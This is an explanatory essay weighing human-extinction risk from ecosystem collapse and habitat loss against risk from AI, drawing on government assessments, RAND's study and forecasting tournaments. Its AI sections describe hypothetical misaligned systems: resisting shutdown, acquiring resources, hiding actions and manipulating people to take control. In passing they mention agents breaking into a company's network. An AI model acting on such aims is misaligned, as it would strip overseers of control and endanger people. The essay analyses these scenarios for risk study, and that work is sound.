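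Kelly's list is a good reason to distrust forecasts that simply extend a trend, but failed warnings about coal don't show that every later warning will fail. Kelly made the opposite mistake in the same article when he treated a pause in warming after 1998 as evidence that climate scientists had exaggerated, and cited a projection of lower temperatures until 2030. The world has since warmed considerably.

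### Why species loss alone probably wouldn't kill everyone

Even people who expect civilisation to collapse often don't expect human extinction. The ecologist William Rees thinks widespread collapse is now unavoidable, but the National Observer (2024) reports that he considers human extinction unlikely unless there is a nuclear war.

People live in so many different places that some could survive a catastrophe that killed almost everyone else. *Extinction of the human species* notes that humanity would die out only if these survivors were also unable to support themselves or have children. The review accepts that deforestation, soil erosion and pollution could make civilisation much less resilient, but finds it implausible that they would lead directly to extinction.

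Kareiva and Carranza argue that civilisation could survive the loss of half the world's species. The EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity, has tried to estimate how many species people need. It lists the services that people need from ecosystems, estimates that each requires between 1 and 20 species, and adds these up. It then multiplies the total by the number of biomes, or types of natural environment, which it puts at between 85 and 500. The results are 7,480 and 81,500 species, which it widens to a range of 5,000 to 100,000. By this estimate, people could survive the extinction of 99% of species, which would take thousands of years at current projected rates.

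The estimate is very rough, and works out at between 88 and 163 species for each type of environment. The EcoResilience Initiative admits that its list of services is incomplete and that it leaves out species that the useful ones need to survive. It also admits to some overcounting, because one species can provide several services or live in several environments, and because some environments, such as temporary salt lakes, would never provide every service. The group also miscalculates 5,000 species as 0.01% of all species, when by its own totals they would be nearly 0.06%.

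A larger problem is that the species people need may be among those that go extinct. A world could have 100,000 species left and still lack the insects that pollinate its crops. A species can also survive in numbers too small to be useful. The EcoResilience Initiative responds that by then people would be closely managing the few species that kept them alive, so losing one would be more like a farming disaster. That is reasonable if governments, laboratories and seed banks are still working, but a world that had lost 99% of its species might not have them.

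The group also argues that ecological collapse rarely spreads. Places devastated by volcanic eruptions or the herbicide Agent Orange did not cause neighbouring ecosystems to collapse, and they tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. The Netherlands has kept only 28% of its natural biodiversity by one index, but is among the richest countries in Europe. These examples are better evidence about local damage than about global damage. A ruined forest can recover because seeds and animals arrive from healthy land nearby, and the Netherlands can buy food from countries with more nature left. If the whole world were as depleted, there would be nowhere else to get seeds or food.

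Despite these weaknesses, the estimate is useful because it clarifies what proving the opposite would require. Someone would have to show that the mass death of species would include ones people cannot replace, happen faster than farmers could adapt, and affect every inhabited region. Kareiva and Carranza do, however, regard climate change, disruption of the water cycle and ocean acidification as threats to civilisation, and they call scientific ignorance the greatest source of existential risk.

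### Tipping points

The arguments so far mostly assume that damage builds up gradually. A tipping point is a threshold past which a change in a natural system sustains itself, so the system can keep deteriorating even if people stop adding to the pressure. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, describes an assessment of 16 parts of the climate system with tipping points, six of which are highly likely to tip at 1.5–2 °C of warming. He also reports early evidence that such changes often set off others, and that larger ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely.

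Most of these tipping points depend mainly on warming. The Amazon rainforest is the most important one for habitat loss, because clearing trees also pushes it towards its tipping point. Trees draw water from the soil and release it into the air, and it falls again as rain over other parts of the forest. When people clear some trees, the rest get less rain. Drier forest burns more easily, and fires kill more trees, which reduces rainfall further. Past some point, much of the forest could turn into savannah, a dry grassland with scattered trees.

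The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) puts this threshold at 20–25% deforestation, when combined with rising temperatures and fires. People have already cleared 17%. The government acknowledges that the real threshold could be higher or lower. It estimates that the change would take 50 to 100 years. That is fast for a forest the size of the Amazon, but it would still give people decades to move, change crops or find other sources of food.

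The assessment lists six regions whose ecosystems matter most to the UK. For each, it gives a date from which there is a "realistic possibility" that collapse will begin. In British intelligence work, that phrase means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%.

| Ecosystem | Collapse could begin from | Time the change would take | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, South East Asia | 2030 | 10 years | Medium |
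| Himalayas | 2030 | 50–1,000 years | Medium |
| Boreal forests, Russia and Canada | 2030 | 40–100 years | Low |
| Mangroves, South East Asia | 2050 | Uncertain | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 2050 | 50–100 years | Low |
| Congo Basin | 2050 | Uncertain | Low |

(The table has seven rows' worth of places because the assessment treats South East Asia's reefs and mangroves as one region and the two boreal forests as separate ones.)

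The Global Challenges Foundation goes further, warning that the collapse of most ecosystems could compromise the biosphere's ability to support human life. It notes that people have exceeded seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Crossing a boundary doesn't mean collapse has begun, though. Land-system change is among those already crossed, and people have continued to feed a growing population since that boundary was crossed. The effects may be delayed, as with extinction debt, but the number of boundaries crossed can't show how severe they will be.

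### What governments fear from ecosystem collapse

The UK government is mainly worried about food and conflict. It judges that the threat damaged ecosystems pose to the country's security and prosperity is highly likely to keep growing to 2050 and beyond without major intervention. The UK imports 40% of its food. If harvests failed in two or more of the world's main farming regions, prices would almost certainly rise sharply, and other governments might keep food for their own people.

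Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. In 2010, heat, drought and fires destroyed 17% of the wheat harvest in western Russia. Russia banned wheat exports, and prices rose around the world. In the UK, more people turned to food banks. In Egypt and Tunisia, the higher prices added to the unrest that became the Arab Spring, though the UK government lists them as only one of many causes. A failed harvest in one country can therefore help bring down a government in another, even when most of the world has enough to eat.

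The assessment attracted attention partly because of how it was released. The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds* (2026) says the government had planned to publish it in October 2025 but reportedly held it back as too negative. It came out in January 2026, after a campaigner made a Freedom of Information request. MPs were due to debate it in September, according to the House of Commons Library's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026).

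Seddon (2026), in *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government*, points out that the government used the same methods it applies to other serious security threats, including planning for a "reasonable worst case". This is sensible for a government that has to prepare for bad outcomes, but it means the assessment is not a forecast of what will probably happen. The 81 experts the government consulted voted on which features of an ecosystem would matter most to the UK if it collapsed, not on when it would collapse.

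The government is highly confident that ecosystems are deteriorating everywhere, moderately confident about the harm to people, and less confident about the risks to security. Its assessment is good evidence that ecosystem collapse could cause serious hardship in many countries at once, and perhaps a global catastrophe if several food-producing regions failed together. The assessment does not cover human extinction and provides no evidence that it would happen.

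### Damage combined with other dangers

Kemp argues that no single hazard is likely to cause human extinction directly, and he thinks that asking whether ecological breakdown could kill everyone by itself is the wrong question. Past mass extinctions had several causes, and so did the fall of states and empires. The danger depends on how a hazard combines with war, disease, inequality and the way people respond.

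One of his examples is Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two similar droughts. It survived the first with few signs of breakdown, but the second coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to be that the city was suffering from warfare and inequality by the second drought. An estimate based only on drought severity would have been wrong at least once.

Kemp also imagines how the last human might die. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4 °C, partly because AI systems have increased energy demand. After a hurricane hits New York, NATO begins spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This worsens international tensions in societies already full of AI-generated disinformation, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war stops the spraying, and temperatures rise sharply within decades. The survivors have few fish to eat because people have already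 damaged the oceans. Wild animals move in response to the heat and spread new diseases, and a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory. The remaining people can't rebuild industry because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone, and they eventually die out.

As Kemp says, the scenario is speculative. It requires many things to go wrong in sequence, and each added condition makes it less likely. In it, nuclear war kills most people, and ecological damage mainly makes it harder for the survivors to recover. Habitat loss could plausibly have this effect, because a society with healthy soils, forests and fisheries has more to fall back on after a disaster.

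The EcoResilience Initiative accepts that ecological collapse could be the final blow to a world already in ruins, but considers its contribution small. Kemp thinks the combined ecological crises have one of the most concerning profiles of any suspected cause of extinction. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to estimate the difference

P(extinction if habitat loss continues) − P(extinction if habitat loss stops),

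with wars, pandemics and new technologies included in both terms. Kemp knows of no comprehensive scientific assessment of whether ecological crises could end humanity, and his own answer is "we do not know". He says the same of every other suspected cause, including AI. His chapter is also mostly about climate change, so it is weaker evidence about forests and wildlife than its title suggests.

The difference could be greater than zero even if habitat loss never kills everyone directly. It would also include some deaths that people might otherwise blame on a machine or a virus. For example, if failing ecosystems caused hunger that led two governments to give AI systems control of their weapons, and those systems started a war, both habitat loss and AI would have contributed to any resulting deaths.

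## How machines might cause human extinction, suddenly or gradually

People who fear human extinction from AI generally worry that someone might use a very powerful system as a weapon or that people might lose control of one, according to Axios' September 2026 explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Most of the detailed arguments are about losing control, suddenly or gradually, of systems that don't exist yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

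### The argument for sudden extinction

The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AI systems more capable than themselves.
2. Some of those systems will be misaligned.
3. At least one misaligned system will gain decisive power, so that people can no longer stop it.
4. Keeping people alive will not serve that system's goals.

If all four are true, the system might kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect of something else. The probability that they are all true is

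P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3),

where P(2 | 1) means the probability of premise 2 if premise 1 is true. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance would get about 6%, and someone who gave each 90% would get about 66%. (These numbers are only illustrations.) Even then, the product is an upper limit on extinction by this route, because a powerful machine with no use for people might still leave some of them alive.

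### Capable systems with the wrong goals

Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches human intelligence, and superintelligence means AI that surpasses it. The main reason to expect either is how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", though he has an interest in saying so. Some researchers also fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves before people can understand them.

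Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued in July 2025 that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023. It also reported that many researchers doubted that predicting the next word in a sentence could lead to general intelligence. The claim of a slowdown now looks wrong, because models have improved a great deal since. The doubts about the method are harder to settle, since nobody knows in advance where a method will stop working. But a machine may not need general intelligence to cause extinction. Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers think a system with extreme abilities in a few areas could be dangerous enough.

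The argument for expecting misaligned AI systems starts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. A very intelligent system could therefore have a trivial or harmful goal. Kasirzadeh recounts an example attributed to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an advanced AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. The AI takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the proof, although nobody meant to create a dangerous machine.

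The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a capable system could have harmful goals. Evidence from real systems doesn't settle how often training will produce such a system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their makers had not intended, but that is very different from having a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival.

Solving misalignment would not remove the danger either, because someone could use an obedient system to commit mass murder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists misuse by malicious actors as a risk alongside misaligned superintelligence. It proposes that governments agree to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without these risks.

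### Power over people

A capable, misaligned system would still have to become too powerful to stop. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any task. Kasirzadeh describes how the process could reinforce itself, with more computing power making a system better at acquiring still more, and each round leaving people less able to intervene. The scenario has no limit like the one on predators in nature, which run short of prey when they multiply too much.

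Taking control would also require far fewer deaths than extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory makes this point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a 2025 reply to a study by the think tank RAND. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and led the country to surrender. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might not even need force if it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them.

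The Dutch example leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. German troops were already in the country when the bombs fell, and an occupying army enforced German rule afterward. A machine without robots would need people to carry out its orders, who could refuse. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

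If those abilities arrive one at a time, people may have a chance to respond. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call such moments checkpoints in their 2023 Noema magazine essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. For example, an AI could take over autonomous weapons of mass destruction only after governments had built them, and everyone else could try to stop governments from building them. Checkpoints are a good reason to think a sudden takeover is harder than it sounds. But they help only if people recognise them and act, which is difficult for governments that fear falling behind a rival.

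### Whether a machine would need people

A machine could achieve many goals, such as proving a theorem, without keeping people alive. For this to lead to extinction, people would also have to threaten the machine or be using something it needed, since having no use for people is not a reason to exterminate them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, both could be true, because people might switch the machine off and they use a great deal of land and energy.

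Richards and colleagues objected that AI needs people. Workers mine the metals, build the power plants and chip factories, and lay the internet cables, and no AI system can maintain itself without them. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity. They conceded that their conclusion could change if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mining to shipping, but thought this unlikely for the foreseeable future, partly because robotics was advancing more slowly than software.

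This is a strong objection to the idea that a machine might kill everyone soon. It is weaker over longer periods, because companies have good commercial reasons to automate mines, ports and factories. A machine that could plan ahead might also cooperate with people until it no longer needed them.

### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory was answering *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war. The team was made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical that AI could cause human extinction. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes their approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively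 an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

The RAND team examined three ways an AI might kill everyone. It asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion about each.

| Route | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
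| Nuclear war | There are too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities would survive unless something else killed them | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but cannot rule it out |
| Deliberate, extreme warming | Someone would have to organise a huge industrial effort and hide it | A true extinction threat, but AI's role in it is unclear |

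Ordinary climate change did not qualify, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles.

Pandemics show why extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Some forecasting studies set the threshold for extinction at fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of eight billion people to cross it. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, since they would include people who already lived in remote places or had isolated themselves.

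RAND concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- It has the objective of causing human extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
- It can persuade people to help it and can hide what it is doing.
- It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last condition is hard to meet because a disaster that killed most people would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI now depends on. The machine would have to survive the shutdown and then find the remaining communities. An AI system that can break into a company's network has made some progress towards controlling physical systems, but that ability does little to meet the other conditions.

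RAND concluded that human extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless a person or system deliberately tried to cause it. Even then, the attempt would face major constraints. But the team did not prove its original hypothesis. It described the warming scenario as a potential falsification, and Vermeer accepts that developers could create an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to. The team also noted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

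Vermeer still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether or not AI was involved.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND had no reason to assume that a much more intelligent system would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. It also thinks RAND's test was too strict, because RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone directly, when the AI would only need to take control first. The group admits that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to confirm or refute it. RAND's arithmetic is good evidence that killing everyone quickly would be very hard, but it is much less informative about what might happen over centuries if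 machines were already in charge.

RAND's finding about intent applies only to three ways of attacking people. In the gradual scenarios, machines or the companies that run them could take away what people need to live without anyone intending to kill them.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They think it matters even more that these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by doing useful work. Governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even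 a harmful ideology will struggle to survive if it destroys the communities that believe in it.

AI could remove that dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might replace people in almost every kind of intellectual work, leaving them much less to move on to. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that insisted on human soldiers might fear losing a war. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked and no one seized power.

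Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could turn into the second. For example, suppose the economy becomes ten times larger while the share of income going to people falls from 60% to 6%. Their total income is unchanged. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy to three times its old level, people can afford only a third as much of either, even though the economy as a whole would still look extremely successful.

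In one proposed route to extinction, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive because serving machines is more profitable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which more capable AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. The paper suggests that, because no single system causes the damage, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

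Governments could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem by making people dependent on the state when the state needed them less. They compare the result to governments that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. If AI systems served as police and soldiers, a government might not need anyone's loyalty, and people could no longer threaten to overthrow it.

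The oil comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would go extinct. Several Gulf monarchies tax their citizens very little and still give them generous benefits. Not needing its citizens gives a government less reason to feed them but no reason to let them starve, especially if machines have made food cheap. For extinction to follow, competition for resources would have to be so intense that no government, charity or landowner could keep even a small population alive. Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes".

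People would probably also notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI companies could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which suggests that resistance can still succeed. Jedlička points out that the gradual scenarios are also based on the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A long pause for any reason would give people more time to change course.

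### Accumulating damage

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is less about people losing their place in the economy than about societies becoming too fragile to recover from a shock.

To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Homes are full of connected devices that criminals can hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Countries cannot organise a joint response because they are handling their own emergencies and few people trust official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

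The mechanism resembles an ecological tipping point, and Kasirzadeh compares it to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. The order of events matters, because the same blackout in a society with steady jobs and trusted institutions might cause only a terrible month. Someone who studied only the cyberattack would therefore underestimate the danger, just as someone who studied only one drought could misjudge the threat it poses to a weakened city.

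Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, because trade and travel recovered. Connections between countries can also help recovery, since places that still have food and electricity can send aid.

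The scenario is also more convincing as a story about collapse than about extinction. It ends with wars and failing infrastructure, which would leave survivors in many places, and Kasirzadeh does not explain how they would all die. A permanent collapse would still be an existential catastrophe. This exact sequence is unlikely, as any detailed story about 2040 would be, but many other combinations of harms could have the same result.

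### The comparison with habitat loss

People have driven other species extinct without malice. A farmer who drains a marsh usually just wants a field, but the frogs that live there die. Kulveit and colleagues propose that machines might likewise drive people extinct without aiming to, if they, or the businesses they ran, took over the land and energy that people need.

Habitat loss did not cause most recorded extinctions, so the usual comparison between machines and humans who destroy habitats gets the history slightly wrong. Its point that extinction does not require malice still holds, since the sailors who brought rats to islands were not trying to exterminate birds.

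Richards and colleagues object to a related claim, that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They know of no species other than humans that has done this. Their counterexample comes from the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated about three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. In their account, one species can eliminate another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment, none of which requires superior intelligence.

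That is a good objection to the claim that machines will kill people simply because they are cleverer, but a much weaker objection to the comparison with habitat loss. The Devonian plants had no intelligence or intentions, but they made the world unlivable for other species, which is what the comparison suggests machines could do. Intelligence would matter mainly because it could help machines acquire resources and overcome resistance.

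Richards and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. They say AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply everything it uses, and they compare this to the way people depend on plants for oxygen. The comparison is less reassuring than they intend, because people clear forests on a huge scale despite this dependence. But people have never come close to eliminating plants, and they grow enormous numbers of useful ones. If machines treated people the same way, some people would probably survive for as long as they were useful, though perhaps not many, and they might not control how they lived.

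The number of powerful AIs may also matter. Forests shrink partly because each landowner profits from clearing trees while everyone shares the damage. A single machine that controlled the whole economy would bear all the harm from losing the people it needed. Each of thousands of competing AI businesses would bear only a small part of that harm, so each might keep taking resources from people even if they all depended on human workers.

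People are also much harder to eliminate than most of the species they have driven out. A bird that lives on one island can lose its entire range in a few decades, while people live on every continent and can move, trade and build shelters. Machines would have to take over or ruin nearly all habitable land to leave people without a habitat. Richards and colleagues also write that "data centers do not build themselves", and people, unlike other animals, can pass laws and refuse to build the next power plant.

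The comparison therefore applies only if people have already lost those powers. It describes what could happen afterwards but gives no reason to expect people to lose control.

Researchers have started looking for ways to measure how far such a process has gone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing the danger with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For the comparison with habitat loss, the most useful figures would be the amounts of land and energy that machines use and people can no longer afford, since these would be the closest equivalent to the FAO's count of cleared forest.

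## Probability estimates from forecasters and specialists

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that AI has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and climate change about 1 in 1,000. His total for all the dangers he listed, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, was 1 in 6.

By these figures, AI is 100 times as likely as climate change to ruin humanity's future. Ord's table has a separate entry for other environmental damage, but none for habitat loss alone. The economist Ezra Karger, interviewed in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), notes that many people cite the table even though it gives only one person's forecasts, and he doesn't specialise in every danger it covers.

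### Kemp's objection to the climate figure

Kemp calls Ord's exact figure for climate change "largely baseless", partly because Ord's definition of existential risk depends on what humanity's potential is. Ord suggests that people first make the world safe and then work out what that potential is, in a worldwide philosophical discussion that could last centuries. Kemp points out that people would then have to reduce the risks to humanity's potential before they could define it.

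This matters less for human extinction, because extinction would destroy humanity's potential, whatever that potential was. Someone who trusts Ord's judgement could still treat his estimate of 1 in 1,000 as an upper limit on the chance that climate change will kill everyone.

Kemp also thinks Ord answered the wrong question. Ord roughly estimated the direct effects of warming and concluded that they would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But people could die out on a planet that was still habitable in places, as they do in Kemp's imagined future. To estimate the danger from extreme warming, someone would need two numbers:

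P(extreme warming) × P(extinction | extreme warming).

Climate research can help estimate the chance of extreme warming. Kemp cites an estimate by Wagner and Weitzman that a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million would give about a 10% chance of more than 6 °C of warming by 2100, although newer research puts the chance slightly lower. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating how likely such warming would be to cause extinction. The writer Mark Lynas thinks that warming of 5–6 °C or more could lead to human extinction, while the journalist David Wallace-Wells guesses that people would survive any warming we can foresee. With a 10% chance of extreme warming, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's figure, if extinction followed in 1% of cases, and 1 in 20 if it followed in half of them.

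Kemp finds Lynas the more convincing of the two writers because Lynas draws on the geological record of past mass extinctions, but still considers his conclusion a guess. Ord's figure for AI is open to much the same criticism, because it uses the same definition of existential catastrophe and there is no geological record to base it on.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Karger is a research director, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to collect estimates from 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts on subjects such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other global threats.

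The participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then teamed up with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. FRI merged these teams so that the two groups had to discuss their disagreements. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. The participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning.

FRI wanted to reward accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. For forecasts beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which people also predict the other participants' answers and score higher the closer they come. It also gave prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar, in a summary she wrote with FRI, cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring tend to make better short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether the same is true of forecasts for the end of the century.

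FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
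| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction, meaning the death of nearly everyone. But superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, almost twice their figure for AI. They may have thought that people in remote places would survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI could seek them out.

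Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters disagree about the size of the risks but agree about the ratios between them, which the figures in her table don't support for AI and nuclear war. Ord thinks AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters thought it about five times as likely to cause extinction.

Neither group expected extinction soon. The superforecasters gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing it by 2030, and the AI experts gave it a 1-in-5,000 chance. Their estimates for 2100 depended partly on whether they expected very capable machines by then. When FRI asked participants in a survey after the tournament to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to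 6%. Even under that shared assumption, the experts' median was six times as high as the superforecasters'.

Participants prioritized AI despite its low estimated probability. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But after the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks, and they put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded relative to nuclear war, even if it deserved less money overall.

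### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of specialists. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote its finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in the effective altruism movement already regarded AI as a major threat. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have had unusually strong opinions about the end of the world.

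The last row of the table is good evidence that the gap does not come from experts being gloomier about everything. The two groups gave nearly identical estimates for non-human causes such as large asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists know reasonably well. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported similar agreement about how much the planet would warm. The two groups disagreed mainly about things that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic or a machine takeover.

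People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease. Karger suggests that some of them may simply think the world is more fragile than other people do. This makes it risky to compare one group's figure for AI with another group's figure for an environmental disaster, since part of the difference could come from how pessimistic each group is.

Some strange answers also don't show up in the medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that seven of the 163 people who estimated the chance of extinction from AI put it at exactly zero. That would mean no evidence could change their minds, which they probably didn't intend. They may have rounded down a tiny number. Karger admits that researchers don't yet know the best way to ask about very small probabilities, and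 members of the public gave far lower figures when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages.

### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI had hoped that discussion would bring the groups closer together, but four months of it hardly moved either one. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be less puzzling if participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, rather than weighing it methodically, and did so more freely when events were too distant to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

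That evidence concerns only people who are worried. Sceptics could also have kept their opinions by dismissing arguments they found strange, and their forecasts about 2100 would not be proved wrong any sooner.

Some participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype. Another participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject.

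The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later tried again with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how FRI brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some not. According to Karger, they each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments by the end. They still didn't converge. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 began about 20 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions they could find to narrow the gap by only about one point.

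The two sides agreed more closely on other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous.

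Both sides would have been alarmed if METR or a similar body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said they would then raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

The original tournament had a similar pattern. Experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, a fairly small difference for such a distant event. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. Many superforecasters could therefore imagine advanced AI in a world that otherwise changed at an ordinary pace.

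### How the early forecasts turned out

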